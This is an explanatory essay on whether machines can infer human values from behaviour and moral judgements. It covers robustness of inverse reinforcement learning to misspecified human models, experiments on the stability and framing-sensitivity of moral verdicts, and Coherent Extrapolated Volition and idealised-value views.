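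The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that reflective equilibrium has no authority unless we have some independent reason to trust the judgements that go into it. A comparison with witnesses supports them. If two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then they are right 69% of the time when they agree. If each is right only half the time, their agreement is no evidence that their answer is correct.

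Daniels conceded some of this by presenting the method as an account of justification and not of truth, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it. Lenman goes further and rejects the idea that moral inquiry tries to discover facts that hold independently of us. Following Bernard Williams, he sees it as a practical project in which people look for rules they can all accept and live by. For that purpose, the starting judgements need to be ours, but they don't need to be correct in some ultimate sense.

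Lenman's answer is enough for someone trying to infer what the phone user values, because the inference is about her. If she reflects on promises and settles on a principle she can stand by, the observer has learned what she thinks, whether or not she is right. The man with the hospital is a harder case. His principle is also his own, and a machine that learned it from him would have learned his values accurately.

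## How much a wrong model of human error matters

No model of how people choose is perfect, so the case for inferring values from behaviour depends on small errors in the model causing only small errors in the inferred values. If a tiny error can cause a huge one, making the models more realistic may never bring an observer close to knowing what someone wants.

Suppose a man chooses something worth 10 to him now over something worth 15 to him one step later. His discount factor is 0.6, so the later good counts for only 9. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 would conclude that the later good is worth less than about 11.1, because 0.9 times its value must be less than 10. If the man could then have either the later good or something worth 12, both immediately, the observer would wrongly pick the one worth 12 for him.

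An observer who makes a better guess, assuming a discount factor of 0.65, avoids this mistake and concludes only that the later good is worth less than about 15.4, which is true. A roughly correct model is good enough in this example, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that it often isn't good enough for inferring a whole reward function.

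They call a planner a behavioural model. The observer assumes one behavioural model, but the person acts according to another. The observer sees the person's complete policy and looks for a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust if every reward function the observer could find this way is close to the person's real one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

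Some changes to a reward function make no difference to what a person does. The most important is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another and compensates for the delay. Let Φ assign a number to each situation, and let a be an action that takes the person from situation s to situation s′. The new reward function is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a woman can walk straight home from work, which is worth 5 to her, or stop at a bakery. Walking to the bakery is worth 2, and walking home from there is worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it is the better route. If Φ is 1,000 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else, walking to the bakery becomes worth 902, and walking home from it −996. The detour is still worth 902 − 0.9 × 996 = 5.6. She would behave the same way with either set of rewards, so an observer can't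 tell them apart by watching her.

But they are equivalent only at 0.9. At 0.91, the detour is worth 5.64 with the original rewards and −4.36 with the new ones, which now favour going straight home.

A second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. If a bus is on time half the time, catching it might be worth 10 whether or not it is late, or 1,010 when it is on time and −990 when it is late. Both average 10. If the bus is really on time only 49% of the time, the second average falls to −10. The third kind of change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This keeps the ranking of policies the same, although a number above 1 makes a noisily rational person more consistent. Skalse and Abate proved in earlier work that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these three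 kinds of change.

### How far apart two rewards are

We can't measure the observer's error by subtracting the inferred rewards from the true ones. Rewards of 100 for tea and 0 for coffee express the same preference as 1 and 0, even though the numbers are far apart. If the rewards are instead 0.001 for tea and 0 for coffee, swapping them barely changes the numbers but reverses the preference.

Skalse and Abate instead remove from each reward function whatever the first two kinds of change can account for, scale what is left to a length of 1, and take half the distance between the two results. Two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. So an observer who can't guarantee an error below 0.5 can't guarantee a better result than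 they would get by assuming that the person has no preferences.

This is a strict measure. Suppose one person scores tea, coffee and water at 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them at 1, −1 and 0. Both would choose tea, but the distance between their scores is 0.5 because they disagree about coffee and water. The strictness is useful because a small distance then limits how much a machine can lose by following the wrong reward function, even when it has to choose between second-best policies.

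### Which errors a model tolerates

The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error. Someone who always picks tea hasn't revealed whether she would take coffee or water next, so the observer may be far from her true ranking even if she is rational. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that an observer with the easier goal of finding only her best policies can do so if the optimality model is exactly right, but has no guarantee if it is wrong in any way.

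Noisily rational models do better. A wrong value of β does no harm, because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. If the observer wants only the person's best policies, her randomness needn't even follow the exponential formula. She only has to take every available action at least occasionally, and the actions she takes most often in each situation have to be the ones that are best for her. This condition is weak, but it rules out the cases that make the inference hard. For example, if the phone user's scrolling is a lapse, then what she does most often in bed at one in the morning is not what is best for her.

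The noisily rational model guarantees a small error in the full ranking of policies only when the person behaves exactly as a noisily rational person with slightly different values would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related guarantee. If a nearby reward function explains how someone demonstrates a task, the reward function that a machine learns from her works about as well in new environments as her own behaviour would. This guarantee is useful when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task.

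Errors about the discount factor are much more serious. However close the assumed factor is to the real one, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal and noisily rational ones. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't distinguish the woman's modest rewards from the extreme ones. If she discounts by 0.91 and the observer chooses the extreme rewards, a machine that plans for her at 0.91 will send her straight home when she would rather stop at the bakery. A better estimate of her discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because a larger Φ cancels the improvement. With Φ at 1,000,000, an error of 0.00001 is enough to reverse the recommendation.

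Nobody knows people's discount factors nearly that precisely, and published estimates vary fairly widely. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which probably describes people better.

A wrong model of the environment also rules out a guarantee, for the reason the bus example shows, even if it is wrong only about the results of one action in one situation.

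Their last result is that no continuous behavioural model is robust to all small differences between how the observer thinks a person behaves and how she really behaves. A model is continuous if a small enough change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour. Suppose tea is worth 0.001 to a noisily rational person and coffee −0.001, with β equal to 1. She chooses tea 50.05% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.95% of the time. A discrepancy of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore make the observer wrong about which drink she prefers.

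### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The tea example depends on rewards very close to zero, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof does too. The woman either barely cares which drink she gets or chooses almost at random, and neither is true of most decisions that matter to people. To exclude such cases, the observer has to assume that the differences in reward between her options are large. Assuming only that the rewards themselves are large isn't enough, because 1,000.001 for tea and 999.999 for coffee represent the same tiny preference.

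Skalse and Abate show that, whatever a person's real reward function is, another one produces the same behaviour and ranks policies very differently once the discount factor or the environment changes. But the alternative may be bizarre. For example, it might assign 902 to a walk to a bakery and −996 to the walk home. Few people have values like these, and most observers would quickly dismiss the possibility.

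In the bakery example, the error in the value of the detour is Φ times the error in the discount factor. If we could assume Φ is never more than 10, an error of 0.01 would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which affects the recommendation only when the two routes are nearly equal in value. The theorem shows that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to badly wrong values, not that it usually does. Behaviour alone can't prevent this, so the observer also needs some prior idea of which values are plausible. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate values might avoid their negative results, but point out that the person's real values have to be among those that remain.

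Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify assumptions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. They test their theory on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by subtracting rewards, assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and rely on a technical condition without showing that it usually holds. These are good reasons not to treat the result as general, but they don't show that the assumptions fail in any particular task.

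Inferring values from continuous choices, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, may be harder. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that, for these choices, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human error can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. The paper proposes training a system to predict rewards from flawed behaviour without writing down a model of the flaws. Like Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn biases, this needs some examples in which the researchers already know what people want.

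### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm a wrong model of human error does. They used simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases that experimenters cannot control. A test on real people would also require knowing their true values, which the experimenters would have to infer from what people did or said, using assumptions that might be wrong.

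The researchers gave their simulated people one bias at a time, at various strengths, such as being too optimistic, overestimating their control over events, weighing losses more heavily than gains, or looking only a few steps ahead. The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

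When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its initial probabilities, because a wrong model can make an observer confident of something false. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer that has learned nothing gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, for a log loss of 4.2. If misleading evidence lowers that probability to 0.1%, the log loss rises to 6.9. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person goes for a nearby reward because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. An observer that thinks she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her than the nearby one.

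An observer who knew the bias often learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had this effect, at least at its most favourable strength. Ordinary noise can help too. Suppose one person values A 1 unit more than B, and another values A 2 units more. If both are rational, they always choose A and look identical. If both are noisily rational with β equal to 1, the first chooses A 73% of the time and the second 88%, so an observer who knows β can tell them apart.

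The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into traffic and the observer had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences. Drivers who looked three or five steps ahead did the same unless they put enough weight on speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. The table shows what the observer learned when it was given the number of steps the driver looked ahead. The last two columns come from a second method, which produced a single estimate of the driver's preferences. A similarity of 1 means the estimate gave the driver's aims the right relative weights, and the last column is a normalised score for driving according to the estimate.

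| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true preferences | Similarity of the estimate | Score when driving by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer started by giving each of the four possibilities a 25% probability, so ending near 25% means it learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers. Yet driving by the poor estimate in the last row still scored 0.856, probably because one manoeuvre suits nearly all preferences in this situation. Wrong values can do little harm in the situation where the observer learned them but much more in others.

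An approximately correct model was often good enough. Given the type of bias a person had but not its strength, the observer usually did much better than when it assumed that her errors were random. It did better even when it had the form of a person's short-sightedness wrong, for example when it assumed that she discounted the future steeply but she actually ignored everything beyond a few steps.

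This is consistent with the theorem about discount factors because the observer in the random environments had only 64 candidate reward functions, each assigning one of four possible values to each of three situations. None included anything like the reward of 902 for the walk to the bakery, and the true reward function was always on the list. Chan and colleagues therefore show that a rough model of someone's biases can be enough for an observer who already knows roughly what that person might want. We can write such a list with some confidence for a driver merging into traffic, but it is much harder to write one for everything a person cares about.

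### Options, information and plans

An observer can also be wrong about a person's circumstances. The researchers Steinhardt and Evans, who consider IRL promising, describe several ways this happens. If the observer wrongly thinks someone could have done something, it may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it. For example, a platform that offers a midnight lock might conclude that the phone user doesn't want one, when she has just never found the setting.

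Observers may also disagree about what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels this an ordinary action treats the blow as reflecting the pilot's values, and the video can't show whether it does.

Missing information causes similar errors, as with the closed noodle shop on Beth's route. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may think it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. People also forget things, and if an observer's model doesn't include forgetting, the observer might see a woman reset her password every week and conclude that she likes resetting it.

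Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of how a wrong model can mislead an observer as evidence accumulates. A woman has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. A perfectly rational person would start on the first day or never, so an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the observer's estimate of how much she cares rises to only slightly above its starting point. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

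Most available records are also too short to show a plan like hers. Companies have brief records of huge numbers of people, but their longer records mainly cover what people do online. A student's browsing history may show months of reading course notes but not the exam or job that the reading led to.

An observer who judges explanations by how well they predict behaviour can choose the wrong one even with a complete record of that behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but if it gets details wrong on two days, it scores 98%, and the observer would choose the model that is wrong about her motive.

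Observing the student more closely might reveal her goal, since people study differently when they have an exam to pass. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain to work, because a less realistic model can predict better. For years, language models that relied on short sequences of words predicted text better than models built on grammar, which seemed closer to how language works. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants, such as whether the student would go on reading if the exam were cancelled. An observer would need some idea of her goals to identify those predictions.

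## Whether moral judgements are stable enough to be evidence

A friend doesn't need a reason to order pasta one evening and pizza the next. But if she says on Monday that capital punishment is wrong and on Tuesday that it isn't, we expect her to have one, because two opposite verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be right. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) compares this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Unless something made her judgement worse on one of the days, we have no grounds for trusting one verdict over the other.

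Unstable judgements are a problem for anyone who infers principles from them. Systems like Delphi learn from verdicts, and a person seeking reflective equilibrium adjusts her principles to them. Rawls's filters don't help if the phone user was calm and confident both when she judged the broken promise on Monday and when she judged it differently on Friday. The problem arises even if there are no moral truths, because an observer who only wants to know what the phone user thinks about promises still has two conflicting answers.

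### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often people reverse their moral judgements. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas in the same order, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

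The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and 49% of ratings changed, by about two points on average. Many of these were changes of degree, such as from "definitely" to "probably", but 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched between approval and disapproval a week later. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than tiny movements around the middle of the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas.

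A rough comparison gives no sign that judgements about trolley cases are less stable than other moral opinions, even though these dilemmas are meant to be hard. When other researchers had people complete a questionnaire about general moral statements twice, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. The comparison is rough because the scales and the delays differed.

Most people seem to reverse a verdict occasionally, so the reversals didn't come from just a few careless participants. In the study, 46% of participants never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one and 16% reversed two. If everybody had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, we would expect about 40%, 40% and 16%, which is fairly close to these results.

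### Did they change their minds?

A reversal would not be a problem if the person had thought about the dilemma during the week and found a good reason to change their judgement. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another six to eight days.

People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again by the third, with odds about five times as high. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes should usually have lasted. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness also did little to predict who would change, although one of these tests was unreliable.

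The researchers also asked people directly, and about 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for about 17% of the shifts between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, which suggests that they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. People are often wrong about their own reasons, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results of the third session. Reasoned change probably explains only a small part of the instability.

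### What asking again can fix

On the optimistic reading, each person has a fixed verdict on each dilemma and sometimes misreports it. Suppose every answer has the same chance e of being a misreport, whatever the verdict is and whatever happened on other occasions. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a misreport, so the chance of a reversal is 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.14 gives an e of about 0.076, which means that people misreport their own verdicts about 7.6% of the time.

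If this is right, repeating a question makes the result much more reliable. The majority of three answers is wrong only when at least two are slips, which has a probability of 3e² (1 − e) + e³, or about 1.6%, where e is the chance that any one answer is a slip. With five answers, the probability falls to about 0.4%. An observer could then treat moral judgements as measurements with a small random error.

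However, the calculation assumes that there is a fixed verdict behind the answers, which critics dispute. The same 14% could arise if people had settled views on 72% of the dilemmas but no view on the other 28%, where they in effect tossed a coin each time. Half of the coin tosses would come out differently the second time. The majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss, so asking again about these dilemmas wouldn't bring an observer any closer to what the person thinks.

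| | Slips from a fixed verdict | Coin tosses on 28% of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that reverse after a week | 14% | 14% |
| Of those, verdicts that reverse again a week later | 50% | 50% |
| Majority of the first three answers differs from majority of the next three | 3% | 14% |

The second row is the same in both columns because, if the order of the answers makes no difference, the odd one out of three is equally likely to be the first, second or third. The first two answers differ if the odd one is first or second, but the person reverses again only if it is second, which is half of those cases. If changes of mind lasted, this figure would be near zero.

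So a third session can distinguish lasting changes from slips and coin tosses, but distinguishing slips from coin tosses requires more answers from each person. If reversals are slips or coin tosses, the odds of reversing next time should be about 11 times as high for someone who has reversed once as for someone who hasn't. The observed ratio was about five, so some reversals could be lasting changes. But the statistical model also allowed for differences between people and between dilemmas, which would tend to lower the ratio even without lasting changes.

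### Ten sessions with the same patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more. Their participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a random order each time.

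People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided people. Having more features to weigh doesn't explain the difference, because the patients in one of the comparisons where nearly everyone agreed differed in five features, as they did in the three that divided people.

Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals well either. After every choice, participants saw a window where they could confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, so not many of the reversals can have been mistaken clicks that they noticed. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one hard comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

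A better predictor of unstable answers was how close the participant considered the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's answers to the hard comparisons (a rank correlation of 0.54). The noisily rational model predicts this. On that model, someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time may have perfectly stable weights, and her inconsistency is a fairly accurate sign that she only slightly prefers A. She may even be indifferent between the patients, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will not be indifferent to the choice.

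Participants answered each comparison up to 20 times, so the data can also show whether everyone is equally consistent. If every participant departed from a fixed verdict 13% of the time, about 6% of those who answered a hard comparison 20 times would have chosen the same patient every time, and about 1% would have chosen their usual patient less than 70% of the time. The actual shares were about 35% and 15%. Some people answered fewer times, but even with ten answers we would expect only 25% and 3%. So on any one hard comparison, many people have a firm verdict, while a minority choose almost at random. An observer can tell these groups apart by asking several times, but can't find a verdict that someone doesn't have.

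Pooling many people's answers can show which option most of them prefer, even if individual answers are unstable. On one comparison, participants chose patient A 53% of the time, and individuals' answers were 86% stable. Boerstler and colleagues say this makes it hard to be certain that A is the dominant choice, and with only 52 people it is. But slips that are equally likely in both directions move a split towards 50–50 without reversing it. If 14% of the answers were slips, the underlying split would be about 54–46, still in favour of A. A larger sample could settle whether most people prefer A, provided that A's supporters and B's supporters were equally prone to slips.

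Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. The small gap may therefore understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers.

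Boerstler and colleagues also simulated people who applied a fixed rule with perfect consistency. Models of the same simulated person's separate sessions agreed 89% of the time, so having only 60 answers to learn from explains much of the disagreement between models of a real person's sessions. Agreement was nine percentage points lower for real people, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. They may be right, but the simulated people never made mistakes, and real people with constant weights who made occasional mistakes would also fall short of 89%.

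### Wavering answers and shifting weights

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in which 404 people completed three to five sessions of 60 choices. The patients now had eight features, including past violent crimes, child dependants and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. About 1,000 other people began the study but missed too many sessions or failed attention checks, so those who remained were probably more conscientious than most, and the true rates may be higher.

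The researchers measured two kinds of stability. Response stability is the share of occasions on which a person gives their usual answer to a repeated comparison. Model stability concerns the weights behind the answers. The researchers fitted a model to each session, and compared how often two sessions' models agreed with how often they would agree by chance:

model stability = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

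If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the result is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The researchers then split the participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers | Fitted weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also came to rely more on one |
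| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their weights changed considerably |

Some of the 153 people in the bottom row may have had constant weights and a lot of noise in their answers, rather than values that kept changing. Slips in a person's answers also distort the weights that a model fits to them, so the two measures are bound to correlate to some extent (their correlation was 0.65). The 153 people also answered more quickly than those whose answers were unstable but whose weights were stable, so they may have thought less about each choice.

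The effect of time is better evidence of real change. Models of two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people's weights were constant and only their answers were noisy, the gap should make no difference. In three of the four tests, models trained on one session from the least stable group also made more errors the further ahead they predicted. So some people's weights seem to drift slightly within two weeks.

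Instability also made people harder to predict. The error rate of neural networks that each learned from a single person's answers was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The difference was only five points for a language model that learned from everyone's answers together, but it did worse than the individual networks in every group. No method could remove the 16-point difference entirely, because if someone chooses her usual patient 80% of the time, even an observer who knows her weights exactly will mispredict one answer in five.

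A system for learning someone's weights therefore has to be designed for the kind of instability in that person's answers. In simulations published a year earlier, Keswani and colleagues modelled two kinds. Some simulated people wavered more when the two patients were close, as in the noisily rational model, while others had weights that varied at random. A system that chose the most informative comparisons still learned faster than one that chose comparisons at random under the first kind of instability, but under the second it did so only when the variation was small. The most informative comparisons tend to be close calls, since an easy choice reveals little about anyone's exact weights, so a system that selects them will collect the least stable answers.

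Even where the drift is real, the choices don't show what caused it. People in the stable groups who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired of weighing eight features in 22-minute sessions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. That seems right, but the reasons will also need checking, because the people with stable answers in their study rated more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

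### Answers that people make up as they go

A more radical explanation of unstable answers is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that ways of asking that should be equivalent produce different rankings. In the classic case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their ranking depends on the method.

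Answers that people construct in this way can look orderly. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which arbitrary numbers, some taken from people's social security numbers, strongly influenced how highly they valued familiar products and simple experiences. The effect didn't diminish as people gained experience with a product, but their later valuations were orderly. Suppose a high number leads someone to offer $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She will then offer more than $30 for a better bottle, and an observer who sees only her offers will think she has a settled taste for wine.

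Stable answers can therefore mislead an observer as well as unstable ones. *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, an MIT Media Lab description of the same line of research, proposes that preferences are malleable until a person makes a first decision and become "imprinted" afterwards. Some of the people who chose kidney patients consistently may have adopted a rule in the first session, perhaps because one feature happened to be at the top of the screen, and then kept to it. Asking them repeatedly would make the rule look more like a deeply held principle.

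Findings about wine prices may not carry over to decisions about who should get a kidney, though. Arbitrary influences can easily shift what people will pay for a bottle of wine because few people have a firm idea of what it is worth in dollars. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec also report cases in which people who had sampled an experience still had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad. That is believable for some unfamiliar experiences, but much less believable for framing an innocent woman. Even an answer constructed on the spot needn't be arbitrary. Someone who works out afresh each time who should get the kidney, starting from the same concerns, will usually reach the same conclusion when one patient has a much stronger claim, as people did on the easy comparisons.

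### Philosophers and the order of questions

Experimenters can test whether moral verdicts are open to this kind of influence by changing something that everyone would call irrelevant and seeing whether the verdicts change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which participants, including professional philosophers, saw the cases. One pair was the trolley cases about diverting the vehicle and pushing someone in front of it. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% of philosophers rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the diverting case came first, compared with 73% when the pushing case came first. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no steadier, at 50% and 75%.

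In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave diverting the vehicle an average of 3.2 when they saw that case first, and 4.2 when they saw it after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the vehicle's path. The midpoint is 4, so the order moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad. It affected the philosophers about as much as the others.

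The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved.

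The experimenters told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these cases or a stable opinion about them before the study. These groups were fairly small, so they may have had a modest advantage that the study missed. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. They found hints that philosophers resist some of them, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

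The order and wording effects are the clearest evidence here that people partly construct their verdicts when asked. The experimenters assigned the order at random and verdicts shifted in a predictable direction, which independent errors can't explain. Repeating the question doesn't remove the problem, because someone who always sees the pushing case first may give the same shifted verdict every time and so appear stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept each person's dilemmas in the same order, so their 14% probably leaves out most of this effect. The kidney researchers shuffled the order, so their figures may include some of it.

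These effects matter for reflective equilibrium too, though 15 seconds of thought is a poor test of a method that may take years. The greater danger is that the order in which a person happens to see cases could affect her principles as well as her verdicts. There were signs of this in the 2012 study, where 62% of the philosophers who saw the diverting case first endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction but too small to mean anything. However, the philosophers' views on another principle in that study, about harming people face to face, did depend on which cases they had just read. On this evidence, we can't say whether principles are more stable than verdicts.

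But some verdicts are steadier than others. The average rating for pushing someone in front of the vehicle changed only from 5.5 to 5.2 when the order of the cases changed, and the transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. The verdict that one may divert the vehicle changed most, and the woman in the formal model of reflective equilibrium gave up that same verdict to keep her principle. Asking the same questions repeatedly in different orders could provide the separate weights that the model lacks, and she would then have had some reason to give up that verdict first. But any prejudice she held firmly would also get a high weight.

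## Whether people would agree after reflection

Suppose the phone user settles on a principle about promises, and her friend, after just as much thought, settles on a stricter one. An optimist would say that at least one of them needs to reflect further. That person may have a fact wrong, be protecting her own interests, or have missed what her principle implies in other cases, and the optimist expects the two to agree once they correct all such errors. If most conflicts between people could be resolved this way, a machine could serve everyone by working out what they would think after enough reflection. Otherwise, somebody has to decide what the machine should do about the remaining disagreement.

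### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known form of this hope in AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. The conflict between Fred and Steve disappears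 because Fred was wrong by his own standards.

Other extrapolations are less clear. Yudkowsky says a volition has "spread" when nobody can predict how it would turn out, and is muddled when it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. It is distant when it would be hard to explain to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky doesn't assume that reflection would make everyone agree about everything. His proposed AI would act only where many people's volitions agreed strongly and few people strongly objected. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would consult a programmer or shut down. But doing nothing can also favour one side. If people remain divided over whether a hospital may turn patients away because of their faith, a machine that does nothing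 lets the hospital keep turning them away.

The proposal also depends on how strongly people hold their wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. If we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, each member of the smaller group would have to care at least six times as much. The machine couldn't measure this strength from choices alone, because strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak ones with little, so it would need some other way to compare people.

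### More than one ideal self

Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines this problem for a single person. It considers the view that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you would value it.

This view handles plain mistakes well. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot that feels nothing. Any procedure that gives Alfred the facts will correct him.

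Procedures that change what people care about are harder to judge. Suppose that a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her ideal self is an egoist if it has read everything relevant, but still an altruist if it has avoided books that would change her in this way. She might call the change brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would call it an insight. On the view Carlsmith is discussing, there is no independent fact about what she should value, so we can't test these procedures the way we can test a clock against the actual time.

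Whether two people would agree can therefore depend on which procedure we choose. An altruist and an egoist end up with the same outlook if both read the novel, but go on disagreeing if neither does. Even agreement wouldn't end every conflict between them, since two egoists may each want the last place in a lifeboat.

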